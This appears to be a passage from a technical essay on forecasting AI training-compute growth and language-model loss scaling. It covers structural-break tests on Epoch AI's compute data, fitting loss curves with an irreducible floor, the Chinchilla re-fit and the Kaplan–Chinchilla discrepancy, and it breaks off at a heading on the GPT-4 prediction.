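Epoch AI's table calls these ranges 90% intervals, but its text calls the October 2016 to August 2019 range an 80% interval.

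For notable models, no alternative was robustly better than a single line. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration, but the data barely constrain its size. Estimated growth after the kink was 5.6x per year, with a range from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. The range is this wide because in some resamples the kink fell so late that few models came after it.

Epoch AI concluded that growth for frontier models slowed to 4.2x per year after about 2018. This result doesn't depend on defining the frontier as the top ten models, because a fit with a jump also had the better BIC in every resample for each cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20. Epoch AI also cites a 2023 analysis by Lohn, which used a stricter definition of the frontier and found a slowdown after about 2017, with a BIC difference of 32.

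Agreement across all the resamples is weaker evidence of a break than it seems, because resampling shows whether the result depends on a few models, not how often the same search would find a break in data without one. Resampling also tends to favour complicated fits, because each resample contains duplicate models that an extra segment can match. For example, the jump for notable models has a BIC 9.5 worse in the real data, which is outside the range from the resamples, yet it is selected in 46% of resamples. Simulating data from a single line, as Christiano did, would be a better test. Shared shocks would also make the BIC differences too large, since BIC assumes the models are independent.

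Cross-validation gives less support for breaks than BIC does. For Google DeepMind's top models, BIC favoured a kink by 26 points and a jump by 34, but both had a higher cross-validated error than the single line, so Epoch AI kept the single line. For frontier models without the AlphaGo outliers, the kink barely reduced the error. However, this kind of cross-validation mostly tests predictions for models released between others in the data, where the two fits are close together. Over a five-year forecast, the single line's 5.3x per year gives 3.3 times as much growth as the kinked line's 4.2x, so the choice of fit affects forecasts much more than it affects the cross-validated error.

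Epoch AI also suggests a plausible cause for the slowdown. In its account, early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it would explain why growth slowed at the frontier and not among notable models in general.

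### When a change of slope outweighs sampling error

If the slope changes by $\Delta b$ orders of magnitude per year right after the last observation, the forecast for $h$ years ahead will be off by $h\,\Delta b$. The change takes the expected outcome outside the prediction interval when

$$|\Delta b|\,h > \text{half the width of the interval}.$$

In the ten-point example, half the width of the 95% interval at five years is 1.02 orders of magnitude, so the break-even change is 0.205 orders per year. To exceed that, growth would have to fall from 4.2x per year to below about 2.6x, or rise above about 6.7x.

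| Years ahead | Half-width (orders of magnitude) | Growth must fall below | Or rise above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.6x per year | 29x per year |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.5x | 12x |
| 3 | 0.92 | 2.1x | 8.5x |
| 5 | 1.02 | 2.6x | 6.7x |
| 10 | 1.32 | 3.1x | 5.7x |

Compute would have to shrink to fall below the interval for a one-year forecast, so ordinary scatter matters more at that horizon than any likely change in growth. Beyond one year, a change in growth quickly becomes more important relative to scatter, because the error it causes grows in proportion to the horizon while the interval widens slowly.

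At the break-even point, about half of outcomes fall outside the interval instead of 5%. A smaller change, such as a fall in the growth rate to 3.4x per year, is still enough to double the mean squared error of a five-year forecast.

The 2018 slowdown was about this large. Epoch AI estimated growth of 6.9x per year when it fitted only frontier models released up to June 2020. Over five years, that rate gives 12 times as much compute as 4.2x per year does, slightly more than the example's five-year factor of 11. If shocks persist, the interval is much wider, and growth would have to fall to about 1.2x per year for compute to fall outside the interval within five years.

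### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose growth falls from 4.2x to 3.3x per year, a difference of 0.105 orders of magnitude. With independent scatter of $s = 0.3$ and $m$ yearly observations after the change, the new slope has a standard error of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{m(m^2-1)/12}}.$$

If the forecaster knows the old slope exactly, the difference between the old and new slopes first exceeds two standard errors with eight new observations. If the forecaster estimates the old slope from ten earlier observations, it takes nine. The chance of detecting the change is then about 50%, and raising it to 80% takes about 16 new observations. Larger changes can be detected with fewer observations.

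| Growth after the change | Delay with one observation a year | Delay with four a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3x per year | 9 years | 5 years |
| 2.6x | 5 years | 3 years |
| 2.0x | 4 years | 2¼ years |

The delays in the table are for a difference of two standard errors between the old and new slopes, with the old slope estimated from ten years of data at the same frequency. They assume the forecaster knows when the change happened, and would be longer if the forecaster had to search for the date.

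Even with four times as many observations each year, detecting a fall in growth to 3.3x per year takes more than half as long. The variance of the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the number of observations per year and to the cube of the time covered, so the delay shrinks only with the cube root of the number of observations per year. More observations average out errors in individual compute estimates, but not shocks that affect all of a year's models.

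If each shock carries over fully into later years, collecting more data points within the same period doesn't help, because the average growth rate depends only on the first and last values. With yearly shocks of 0.42 orders of magnitude, it would take more than 60 years of data to distinguish growth of 3.3x per year from 4.2x per year, even if the old growth rate were known exactly.

Growth is estimated to have slowed around 2018, but Epoch AI did not report strong evidence of this until 2024, even though it had data on several frontier models a year. Its 2022 study found slower growth among large-scale models but could not distinguish it from noise.

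### Choosing which years to fit

Fitting only recent years makes the estimated growth rate much less precise. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x per year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. Compounded over five years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 30,000. The interval for the whole period from 2010 is 3.7x to 4.6x, and its ends differ by a factor of 3 over five years.

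Noise in a short window can also look like a slowdown. In the ten-point example with constant growth, a fit to all ten years gives 4.2x per year, a fit to the last six gives 3.5x, and a fit to the last five gives 3.0x. Using the last five years instead of all ten lowers the five-year forecast by 90%.

Even when growth has changed, keeping some data from before the change can be better. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) explain in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that older data bias the forecast but reduce its variance. They recommend using more of the older data when the break is small, when there are few observations after it, or when the data have become noisier since.

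*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) turns this trade-off into a test of whether a break was large enough for a forecast from the later data alone to be more accurate than one from all the data. In the simplest case, where the break date is known, the 5% threshold is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for a test of whether there was any break. In a large database of macroeconomic series, the standard search found two to three times as many breaks as this test did.

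Forecasters can also average forecasts from several estimation windows, which doesn't require knowing when the growth rate changed. *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows* (Pesaran and Pick, 2010) analysed a random walk whose growth term changes once. With 100 observations and a change as large as the standard deviation of the shocks, averaging typically reduced the mean squared error of the next forecast by about a third of the shock variance, compared with using all the data. When growth didn't change, averaging raised the error by about 1% of that variance.

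Averaging loses more accuracy with ten observations. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the fitted line five years ahead, if growth starts at 4.2x and changes in year 6, and the scatter is independent. The average combines the logarithms of six forecasts, which use the last five, six, seven, eight, nine and ten years of data.

| Growth from year 6 | All ten years | Average of six windows | Last five years |
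|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2x (no change) | factor of 2.1 | factor of 2.6 | factor of 4.8 |
| 3.0x | factor of 4.6 | factor of 3.3 | factor of 4.8 |
| 2.1x | factor of 17 | factor of 5.8 | factor of 4.8 |

Growth would have to fall to about 3.0x per year before the last five years alone forecast as well as all ten. Averaging is never far from the best choice in this table, so it is a sensible default when a forecaster suspects a moderate change but can't confirm it. Hansen prefers to split the data at the estimated break, arguing that simulations show little gain from more complicated methods. That seems reasonable for long series, but a line fitted to only five observations after the break is too uncertain.

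### Causes that could change the trend

Because the tests are so slow, a forecaster also has to consider what has driven growth and whether it can continue. The limit on training time is the easiest to quantify. Without extra chips to compensate, it would cut compute growth to about 2.7x per year, which is close to the break-even rate for a five-year forecast in the ten-point example.

Chip production could impose a tighter limit. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If frontier training compute kept growing 5x per year and chip sales 2.5x, and training runs stopped getting longer, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power would have to double every year. Starting from 2%, that share would reach 100% in less than six years.

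So far, the leading companies have avoided this limit by growing faster than everyone else. Epoch AI argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could do this because their revenue and funding rose quickly and others still held much of the world's AI compute. Within a few years, the two companies may hold a much larger share, and their growth would then depend more directly on total chip production. Production would have to accelerate to sustain the current pace, but spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a further acceleration would require dramatic economic changes. If growth in training compute fell from 5x to 2.5x per year, a forecast with intervals as wide as the example's would fail after a little over three years.

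An electricity shortage would have a similar effect, because it would limit how many chips companies could run. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) identifies larger clusters as probably the main driver of frontier compute growth since 2018, so a limit on cluster size would affect the main source of that growth. It also attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending, which can't outpace companies' revenue and funding indefinitely.

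A shift in how companies use compute can change the growth rate of total training compute even if no limit applies. Suppose a company keeps initial training at a constant size while compute for reinforcement learning starts at 10% of that amount and grows tenfold each year. Total training compute would grow 1.8x in the first year, 5.5x in the second and 9.2x in the third. A test on the total would show an acceleration, although neither component's growth rate had changed. Fitting the two components separately would avoid this error, if companies published both.

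Inference, meaning running trained models for users, could have the opposite effect. A company that uses more of its chips to serve customers has fewer left for training, so its largest training run could grow more slowly while its total compute keeps rising.

A forecaster can know that a limit exists without knowing when it will start to slow growth. Epoch AI describes a January 2022 report by Lohn and Musser, who extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and concluded that cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties made it unsustainable. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. They were right that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last, but frontier compute still grew about 4x per year until at least May 2024. A forecaster who had expected growth to stop would have made a larger error than one who extended the 4x trend.

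## Fitting loss against compute when loss has a floor

A straight line fitted to log loss against log compute implies that loss falls towards zero as compute grows, but a language model's loss has a floor above zero because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Extended far enough, the line predicts a loss that no model can achieve. Over the range of a typical experiment, the line may still fit so well that the missing floor doesn't show up in R². Forecasters can fit the floor along with the slope, but it lies well below the losses they have measured, and curves with quite different floors can match the same data almost equally well.

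### Irreducible loss

A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Even the best possible model of fair coin flips, which gives each side a probability of 50%, has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. This minimum is called the irreducible loss, $E$. Researchers can calculate $E$ for artificial tasks whose true probabilities are known. For example, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small models to predict random walks on graphs, where $E$ follows from the probability of each step. Nobody knows the true probabilities for natural text, so researchers have to estimate $E$ from the fit.

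The usual curve for loss against compute adds a power law to the floor:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}.$$

The excess loss, $L - E$, is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the loss itself is not. Its slope on those axes is

$$\frac{d \log L}{d \log C} = -\gamma\left(1 - \frac{E}{L}\right).$$

The slope is close to $-\gamma$ when the loss is far above the floor and approaches zero as the loss nears the floor. A fitted straight line averages these slopes, so it is too steep for any run larger than those used in the fit.

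Even the excess loss follows a power law only over a middle range. As *Foundations of the Scaling Law* explains, models with very little training data do no better than a best guess, and their loss stays on a plateau. A forecaster who includes such runs would fit one exponent to two regimes.

### The compute-optimal exponent

Training compute depends on both the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. In DeepMind's Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave each its own power law:

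$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite training. To find the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, substitute $D = C/(6N)$ and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero. This gives

$$\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta},$$

so the two terms keep a fixed ratio as compute grows. Combining this condition with $6ND = C$ gives

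$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

Both terms then shrink at the same rate, and the excess loss is a power law in compute:

$$L(C) - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is smaller than both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ because each increase in compute has to go toward both a larger model and more data. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, $\gamma$ is half their value.

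In *Chinchilla Scaling*, a re-fit of the Chinchilla data, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) of Epoch AI estimated $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. These values give $\gamma = 0.178$ and

$$L(C) = 1.817 + 2708\,C^{-0.178}.$$

Halving the excess loss therefore takes $2^{1/0.178}$, or about 49, times as much compute.

The curve applies only to runs that split compute optimally between parameters and data. If a company made its models larger but kept training them on 300 billion tokens, as several did before the Chinchilla study, the data term would stay at 0.13 and loss would level off at 1.95 instead of 1.82. A curve fitted to those runs would have a higher floor even though the text was just as predictable.

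### A straight line that falls below the floor

Suppose a forecaster trains four compute-optimal models at 10^18 to 10^21 FLOP and measures exactly the losses the re-fitted curve predicts. An OLS fit of log loss against log compute gives a slope of −0.060 and an R² of 0.986.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss on the curve | Loss on the straight line | Curve relative to line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 (fitted) | 3.49 | 3.43 | +1.9% |
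| 10^19 (fitted) | 2.93 | 2.98 | −1.9% |
| 10^20 (fitted) | 2.55 | 2.60 | −1.8% |
| 10^21 (fitted) | 2.31 | 2.26 | +1.8% |
| 10^22 | 2.14 | 1.97 | +9% |
| 10^23 | 2.03 | 1.72 | +18% |
| 10^25 | 1.91 | 1.30 | +47% |

The fitted line falls below the irreducible loss at about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, only 40 times the compute of the largest run. At 10^25 FLOP, its nominal 95% prediction interval runs from 0.96 to 1.77, so even the top of the interval is below the floor. Discarding the smaller runs doesn't fix this, since a line through only the two largest runs still predicts a loss of 1.53 at 10^25 FLOP.

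The residuals do show the problem. They are high, low, low and high, the pattern a straight line leaves when fitted to any curve that flattens out. Adding a squared term to the regression would remove 99.9% of the remaining sum of squares, so almost none of the misfit is random. The squared term is useful for detecting the bend but not for forecasting, because the resulting parabola reaches its minimum near 2 × 10^23 FLOP and predicts rising loss after that.

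This check needs a wide range of compute. If each measured loss had a random error of 0.5%, the bend in the example would be about seven standard errors from zero. Four runs spread over one order of magnitude instead of three would show only a ninth as much bend, which is less than one standard error. A straight line would then appear to fit well, with no pattern in the residuals, even though it was wrong.

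The slope also gives a misleading idea of how quickly models improve, because the line's exponent of 0.060 is a third of the true 0.178. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make an exponent too small by more than a factor of two. The exponent is too small for the excess loss, which pushes the forecast up, but the line applies it to the whole loss, including the part that can't shrink, which pushes the forecast down.

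In real training runs, too, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the frontier of lowest loss for each amount of compute curved as models grew, so lines fitted to the first, middle and last thirds of its points gave different predictions.

### Estimating the floor

The simplest remedy is to assume a floor, subtract it from every loss and use OLS on the logarithms of what remains. The result depends heavily on the assumed floor, as the table shows for the same four losses.

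| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | R² | Predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP | Compute to reach a loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 0.060 | 0.986 | 1.30 | 8 × 10^21 |
| 1.70 | 0.157 | 0.9995 | 1.84 | 8 × 10^22 |
| 1.817 (correct) | 0.178 | 1 | 1.91 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 1.90 | 0.198 | 0.9996 | 1.97 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 2.00 | 0.229 | 0.997 | 2.04 | never |

A floor that is too low makes the exponent too small, because the fit treats part of the irreducible loss as loss that more compute could remove. A floor that is too high makes the exponent too large. The residuals again show the direction of the error, running high, low, low, high if the floor is too low and low, high, high, low if it is too high. But with a floor of 1.70 or 1.90, the fitted losses are within about 0.5% of the true ones, so ordinary noise could easily hide the pattern.

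The last two columns show that predicting the loss at a given compute is much safer than predicting the compute needed to reach a given loss. Moving the floor from 1.70 to 1.90 changes the predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP by only 7%, but it changes the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0 by a factor of 15. The curve is so flat near the floor that a small error in loss corresponds to a large error in compute.

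Nonlinear least squares chooses $E$, $K$ and $\gamma$ together to minimise the sum of squared errors, so the forecaster doesn't have to assume a value for the floor $E$. There is no closed formula for all three, but the search is easy for a single curve. For any trial value of $\gamma$, the loss is a linear function of $C^{-\gamma}$, so OLS gives $E$ as the intercept and $K$ as the slope. The forecaster repeats this for many values of $\gamma$ and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

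This method still can't make up for limited data. With errors of 0.5% in the four losses, the standard errors would be about 0.08 for the estimated floor and about 0.016 for the exponent. The errors in the two estimates are strongly correlated and partly cancel in a forecast, so the predicted loss at 10^25 FLOP would have a standard error of only about 0.06. These figures assume the formula is exactly right.

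Hoffmann and colleagues used a third method, which minimises the Huber loss on the difference between the logarithms of predicted and observed loss. Their threshold was 10^−3, or an error of roughly 0.1%. They found that larger thresholds made the fit follow the small runs too closely and predict larger held-out runs poorly. The formula fits small runs worse than large ones, so Huber loss in effect treats many small runs as outliers. That probably helps the forecast, but it can also hide evidence that the formula is wrong.

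The choice between Huber loss on logarithms and ordinary mean squared error seems to matter less than the floor does. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula both ways and tested the fits on held-out runs with up to 1,024 times more compute. The average errors were roughly 9% and 11% on one set and nearly identical on another, compared with about 1% on the fitted runs. The two fits used different search algorithms, so the gap on the first set may not come from the objective.

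Comparing two designs by extrapolating their curves is especially risky because the floor eventually determines which curve is lower, and estimates of the floor can vary widely. When Lourie and colleagues estimated the same law repeatedly from separate samples of 128 small runs, the estimates agreed well near the data, but their floors differed wildly. The team then compared placing normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range, before or after each block. Fits with a separate floor for each design eventually predicted lower loss for placing the layers after each block, at scales beyond those tested, while fits with a shared floor kept the loss lower for placing them before. The second result matches current practice, and a shared floor seems the more reasonable assumption when both designs are trained on the same text.

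### What went wrong in the published Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla study estimated the best split between parameters and data in three ways. Two of them suggested about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. The third method fitted the formula with a floor, and the published values of the formula's constants implied a ratio of about 70.

Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data, so they reconstructed 245 of the more than 400 runs from a published chart. They read model size and compute from each point's position, and loss from its colour, with an accuracy of about 0.01 in loss. They then fitted the same formula with the same Huber objective and found two problems with the published values.

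The first was rounding. The paper gave $\beta$ as 0.28, while comments in its source files gave 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens, the rounding makes the data term 13% too large and adds about 0.04 to the predicted loss. Though small relative to the total loss, this error is large relative to the excess loss, which falls to 0.09 by 10^25 FLOP. Using the unrounded parameters closed almost nine-tenths of the gap in log likelihood between the published fit and the re-fit.

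The other problem was that the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum. An algorithm such as L-BFGS adjusts the parameters step by step and stops when further progress looks negligible. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it. Averaging doesn't move the minimum, but with more than 400 runs it makes every improvement more than 400 times smaller, which triggered the stopping rule too early. One of the study's lead authors confirmed this after the first version of the re-fit appeared.

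Stopping the optimiser too early also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval from 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. They calculated it by bootstrapping, but on each resample the optimiser stopped with the parameters close to where they started, so the estimates barely differed. Besiroglu and colleagues found an interval about 50 times wider and calculated that one as narrow as the published interval would have required about 600,000 training runs.

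The re-fit also excluded five runs with very little data for their size, because their losses were far higher than the formula could match. Including them changes the floor again. The last three columns of the table show the results of the compute-optimal formula for each set of parameters.

| Fit | Floor | Exponent γ | Loss at 10^21 FLOP | Loss at 10^25 FLOP | Compute to reach a loss of 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
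| Published, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.155 | 2.30 | 1.84 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Re-fit without the five runs | 1.82 | 0.178 | 2.31 | 1.91 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Re-fit with the five runs | 1.89 | 0.196 | 2.31 | 1.96 | 1 × 10^24 |

The three curves agree to within 1% at 10^21 FLOP but differ by a factor of about 12 in the compute needed to reach a loss of 2.0. The five excluded runs make up only 2% of the reconstructed data but account for a factor of about 4 of that difference.

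The practical advice about model size held up better than the fitted values. The re-fit implies about 20 tokens per parameter, or 26 with the five runs included, which agrees with the study's other two methods. At Chinchilla's compute budget, the re-fitted formula gives an optimal size of 72 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion that DeepMind chose, while the published formula gave 40 billion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method and results against perturbations and also found the advice robust. The advice is less certain at larger scales. For models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

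### Near-equal fits with very different forecasts

Correcting the optimiser doesn't remove all of the ambiguity. In October 2026, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, asked how much forecasts can differ among parameter sets that fit the same runs about equally well. They used four published series of training runs:

| Series | Runs fitted | Compute range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's DCLM models | 149 | 10^18 to 4 × 10^22 |
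| Delphi, an open suite from the Marin project | 81 | 3 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla (from Epoch AI's reconstruction) | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Meta's Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |

Each series was first fitted with the standard Chinchilla procedure, which starts a local search from each of 3,125 grid points and keeps the best result. The next step was to look for other parameters that fitted at least as well but gave the highest or lowest possible loss at 300 times the compute of the largest run. These parameter sets form a continuous region in which changes in the floor, coefficients and exponents offset one another. Between the extremes of that region, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best series and 146 in the worst.

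Part of this spread comes from poor optimisation. The standard procedure's fits were 2% to 180% worse than the best possible fit on the Huber objective, and more alternatives can match a worse fit. Finer grids generally narrowed the spread, but for Llama 3, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

Mlodozeniec and Frei made an artificial series of ten runs from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP, with 2% noise, to show that ambiguity can remain even with nearly perfect optimisation. When extrapolated to 300 times the compute of the largest run, two curves with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum differed by a factor of 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A statistical interval would probably be wider still, because a 1% tolerance is very strict. With ten points, three parameters and normal errors, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would allow fits with a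 sum of squares roughly 80% above the minimum.

Their remedy is a search method called branch and bound, which can prove how good a fit is. It works in four steps:

1. Rewrite the formula so that increasing any parameter raises the predicted loss for every run, or leaves it unchanged.
2. Divide the possible parameter values into boxes. The lowest and highest corners of a box then limit every prediction made inside it, which gives a minimum fitting error for the whole box.
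3. Discard any box whose minimum error is worse than the best fit found so far, and split the remaining boxes into smaller ones.
4. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

A variant of the search finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits within the tolerance, so a forecaster can report that range instead of the forecast from one arbitrary curve. For a three-parameter curve of loss against compute, each end of the range took less than a minute to calculate. The five-parameter formula required too much computation at the tolerances needed, so the factors of 14 and 146 come from an ordinary local search, and the true ranges could be wider.

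The range covers only ambiguity within the chosen formula, so it can miss the true value when the formula is wrong, as it did for the artificial series. The true curve there was a power law with no floor, whose exponent fell from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The fitted formula could represent this flattening only as an approach to a floor. At 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the range certified to contain every near-optimal fit's prediction was 0.12 to 0.24, while the true curve gives a loss of about 0.045. A forecaster who sees a log-log plot flatten therefore can't assume that loss is approaching a floor, since a lasting change in the exponent looks much the same over a limited range of compute.

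Some evidence supports the general shape of the Chinchilla formula. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, both including a floor. The power laws had mean squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller when they varied the amount of data and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller when they varied model size. But they found that the two-variable Chinchilla formula often fitted much worse than a separate curve, with its own floor, for each model size or amount of data.

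Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, identified a specific fault in the two-variable formula. Adding separate terms for parameters and data implies that more data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In a large grid of training runs, they found instead that increasing both together lowered loss by more than the two separate gains. The Chinchilla formula was accurate in the middle of the grid but had errors of several percent in the corners, where models had unusually much or little data for their size. They proposed raising the sum of the two terms to a power $k$:

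$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives back the Chinchilla formula. The best split of compute follows from the same condition as before, so the compute-optimal exponent becomes $k\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. For runs beyond the grid in one direction, the extra parameter cut the average error by roughly half or more. For the largest runs, beyond the grid in both directions, it cut the error from 5.2% to 0.7% in one dataset but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in the other.

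The two formulas also give best ratios of tokens to parameters that differ by up to a factor of 100 at frontier levels of compute. The Chinchilla guidance may thus be robust to changes in the data and the fitting procedure but not to a change in the formula. When two formulas fit the available runs about equally well, a forecaster should extrapolate both and include the gap between them in the uncertainty.

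## How far loss fits have predicted larger training runs

Researchers have fitted loss curves to small training runs and checked them on runs with roughly 70 to 10,000 times more compute. Some predictions were very accurate, while others were off by about 10%. A curve that predicts loss well can still lead to poor choices about how to build the larger model, as happened with the first influential scaling laws.

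### Kaplan's laws and the point where they collide

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted power laws to the loss of models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Loss fell as $N^{-0.076}$ when limited by model size, as $D^{-0.095}$ when limited by data, and as $C^{-0.050}$ when limited by compute that was split optimally between model size and data. The compute law held over eight orders of magnitude. None of the three laws included a minimum loss, although the team noted that loss must eventually level off.

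The best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$, which left little of any extra compute for more data. Kaplan and colleagues worked out that this makes their own laws contradict each other:

1. If training never repeats data, the number of tokens grows as about $C^{0.26}$.
2. By the data law, loss then can't fall faster than $C^{-0.095 \times 0.26}$, or about $C^{-0.025}$.
3. The compute law has loss falling as $C^{-0.050}$, so it eventually predicts a lower loss than the data allow.

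"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its compute and data trends for loss would collide at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7. It concluded that the laws must break down at or before that point, but cautioned that these numbers could be ten times too high or too low. Recalculating the collision from the paper's rounded exponents gives about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times higher. The largest model in the paper would have used about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP on the default training schedule, so the original estimate was at about 750 times the compute of that run.

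The first test came four months later, when OpenAI's GPT-3 paper reported that loss had followed the compute trend for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Training GPT-3 used about a third of the compute at the estimated collision point.

The two laws conflict mainly because the data grows slowly. If tokens grow as $C^{0.5}$ instead, loss can fall as $C^{-0.048}$ under the data law, and the two laws hardly conflict. The conflict was therefore an early sign that the recommended split might be wrong, even though the loss predictions were still accurate.

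### The Chinchilla exponent

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should both grow as about $C^{0.50}$, where $C$ is training compute. If compute increases 1,000-fold, the model grows 155-fold and the dataset 6.5-fold under Kaplan's exponents, while both grow 32-fold under Hoffmann's. A developer who starts with 20 tokens per parameter and follows Kaplan's exponents through that increase ends with fewer than one token per parameter.

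The effect on loss is much smaller. If a developer has the best split at 10^21 FLOP and follows Kaplan's exponent to 10^24 FLOP, the loss on Epoch AI's re-fitted Chinchilla curve is only about 1% higher than it could be. But a developer with the right split could reach the same loss with less than half the compute. A wrong split is hard to see in a plot of loss because the loss curve is flat near its optimum.

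DeepMind tested the new exponent by building Chinchilla. The model used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 200 times (2.3 orders of magnitude) as much as the largest run in Epoch AI's reconstruction of the study's data. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used a similar amount of compute. This was a successful test of the predicted split of compute between model size and data, but not of a numerical loss forecast. Pearce and Song (2024) write in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that developers put more of their compute into model size after Kaplan's study, then moved to smaller models with more data after Chinchilla.

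### Why the two studies disagreed

Pearce and Song trace most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. A language model has embedding parameters, which turn each token into a list of numbers, and Kaplan's team left them out because this made the trends look cleaner. The omission is negligible in a large model but not in a small one. If a model's depth grows in proportion to its width, its embedding parameters grow with the width and its other parameters with the cube of the width. For $N$ non-embedding parameters, a fit to the Chinchilla models gives a total of

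$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}.$$

At 10 million non-embedding parameters, embeddings make up half of the total. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) compares Kaplan's parameter count with one that includes the output layer, using actual model shapes. Kaplan's count is 94% lower for a model with 5.2 million parameters, 52% lower at 37 million and 8% lower at 902 million. From the smallest of these models to the largest, the count that includes the output layer grows 174-fold, while Kaplan's grows 2,500-fold.

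When Pearce and Song substituted this relation into the Chinchilla formula, the best model size was no longer a power law in compute. With the re-fitted constants, the local exponent is about 0.76 for very small models, rises briefly, and then falls to 0.51 for large ones. They simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes and fitted a single power law to the results, as Kaplan's team had done. The exponent was 0.78 with the re-fitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. A single power law described small models fairly well, but it missed the fall in the exponent that mattered for large ones.

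They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, to check the explanation.

| Parameters counted | Learning rate | Exponent for best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Tuned, no decay | 0.49 |
| Non-embedding | Tuned, no decay | 0.74 |
| Total | Same for all models, no decay | 0.58 |
| Total | Tuned, one decay schedule (as in Kaplan's study) | 0.46 |
| Total | Tuned, several decay schedules (as in Chinchilla) | 0.49 |

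The first two rows use the same training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that Kaplan's learning-rate schedules caused the gap, but changing the schedule moved the exponent only slightly and widened the gap.

Porian and colleagues reran Kaplan's experiments at larger scale and found three causes. The most important was again a miscount, this time of the compute used by the output layer. The second was the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. Kaplan's team kept its length fixed, which made it too long for small models and made them look inefficient. The third was incomplete tuning of other hyperparameters. Like Pearce and Song, they found that matching the learning-rate decay to the length of training had little effect on the split.

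The two studies also gave different exponents for loss against compute: 0.057 for Kaplan's runs at a fixed batch size, and 0.155 to 0.178 for Chinchilla. Part of the gap arises because Kaplan's fit had no floor for the loss. When Pearce and Song simulated losses from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embeddings and fitted a line without a floor, they got exponents of 0.066 to 0.069. Leaving out the embeddings also made the simulated curve look straighter over Kaplan's range, which helped hide the missing floor, so a line could fit well over many orders of magnitude and still be wrong.

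### The GPT-4 prediction

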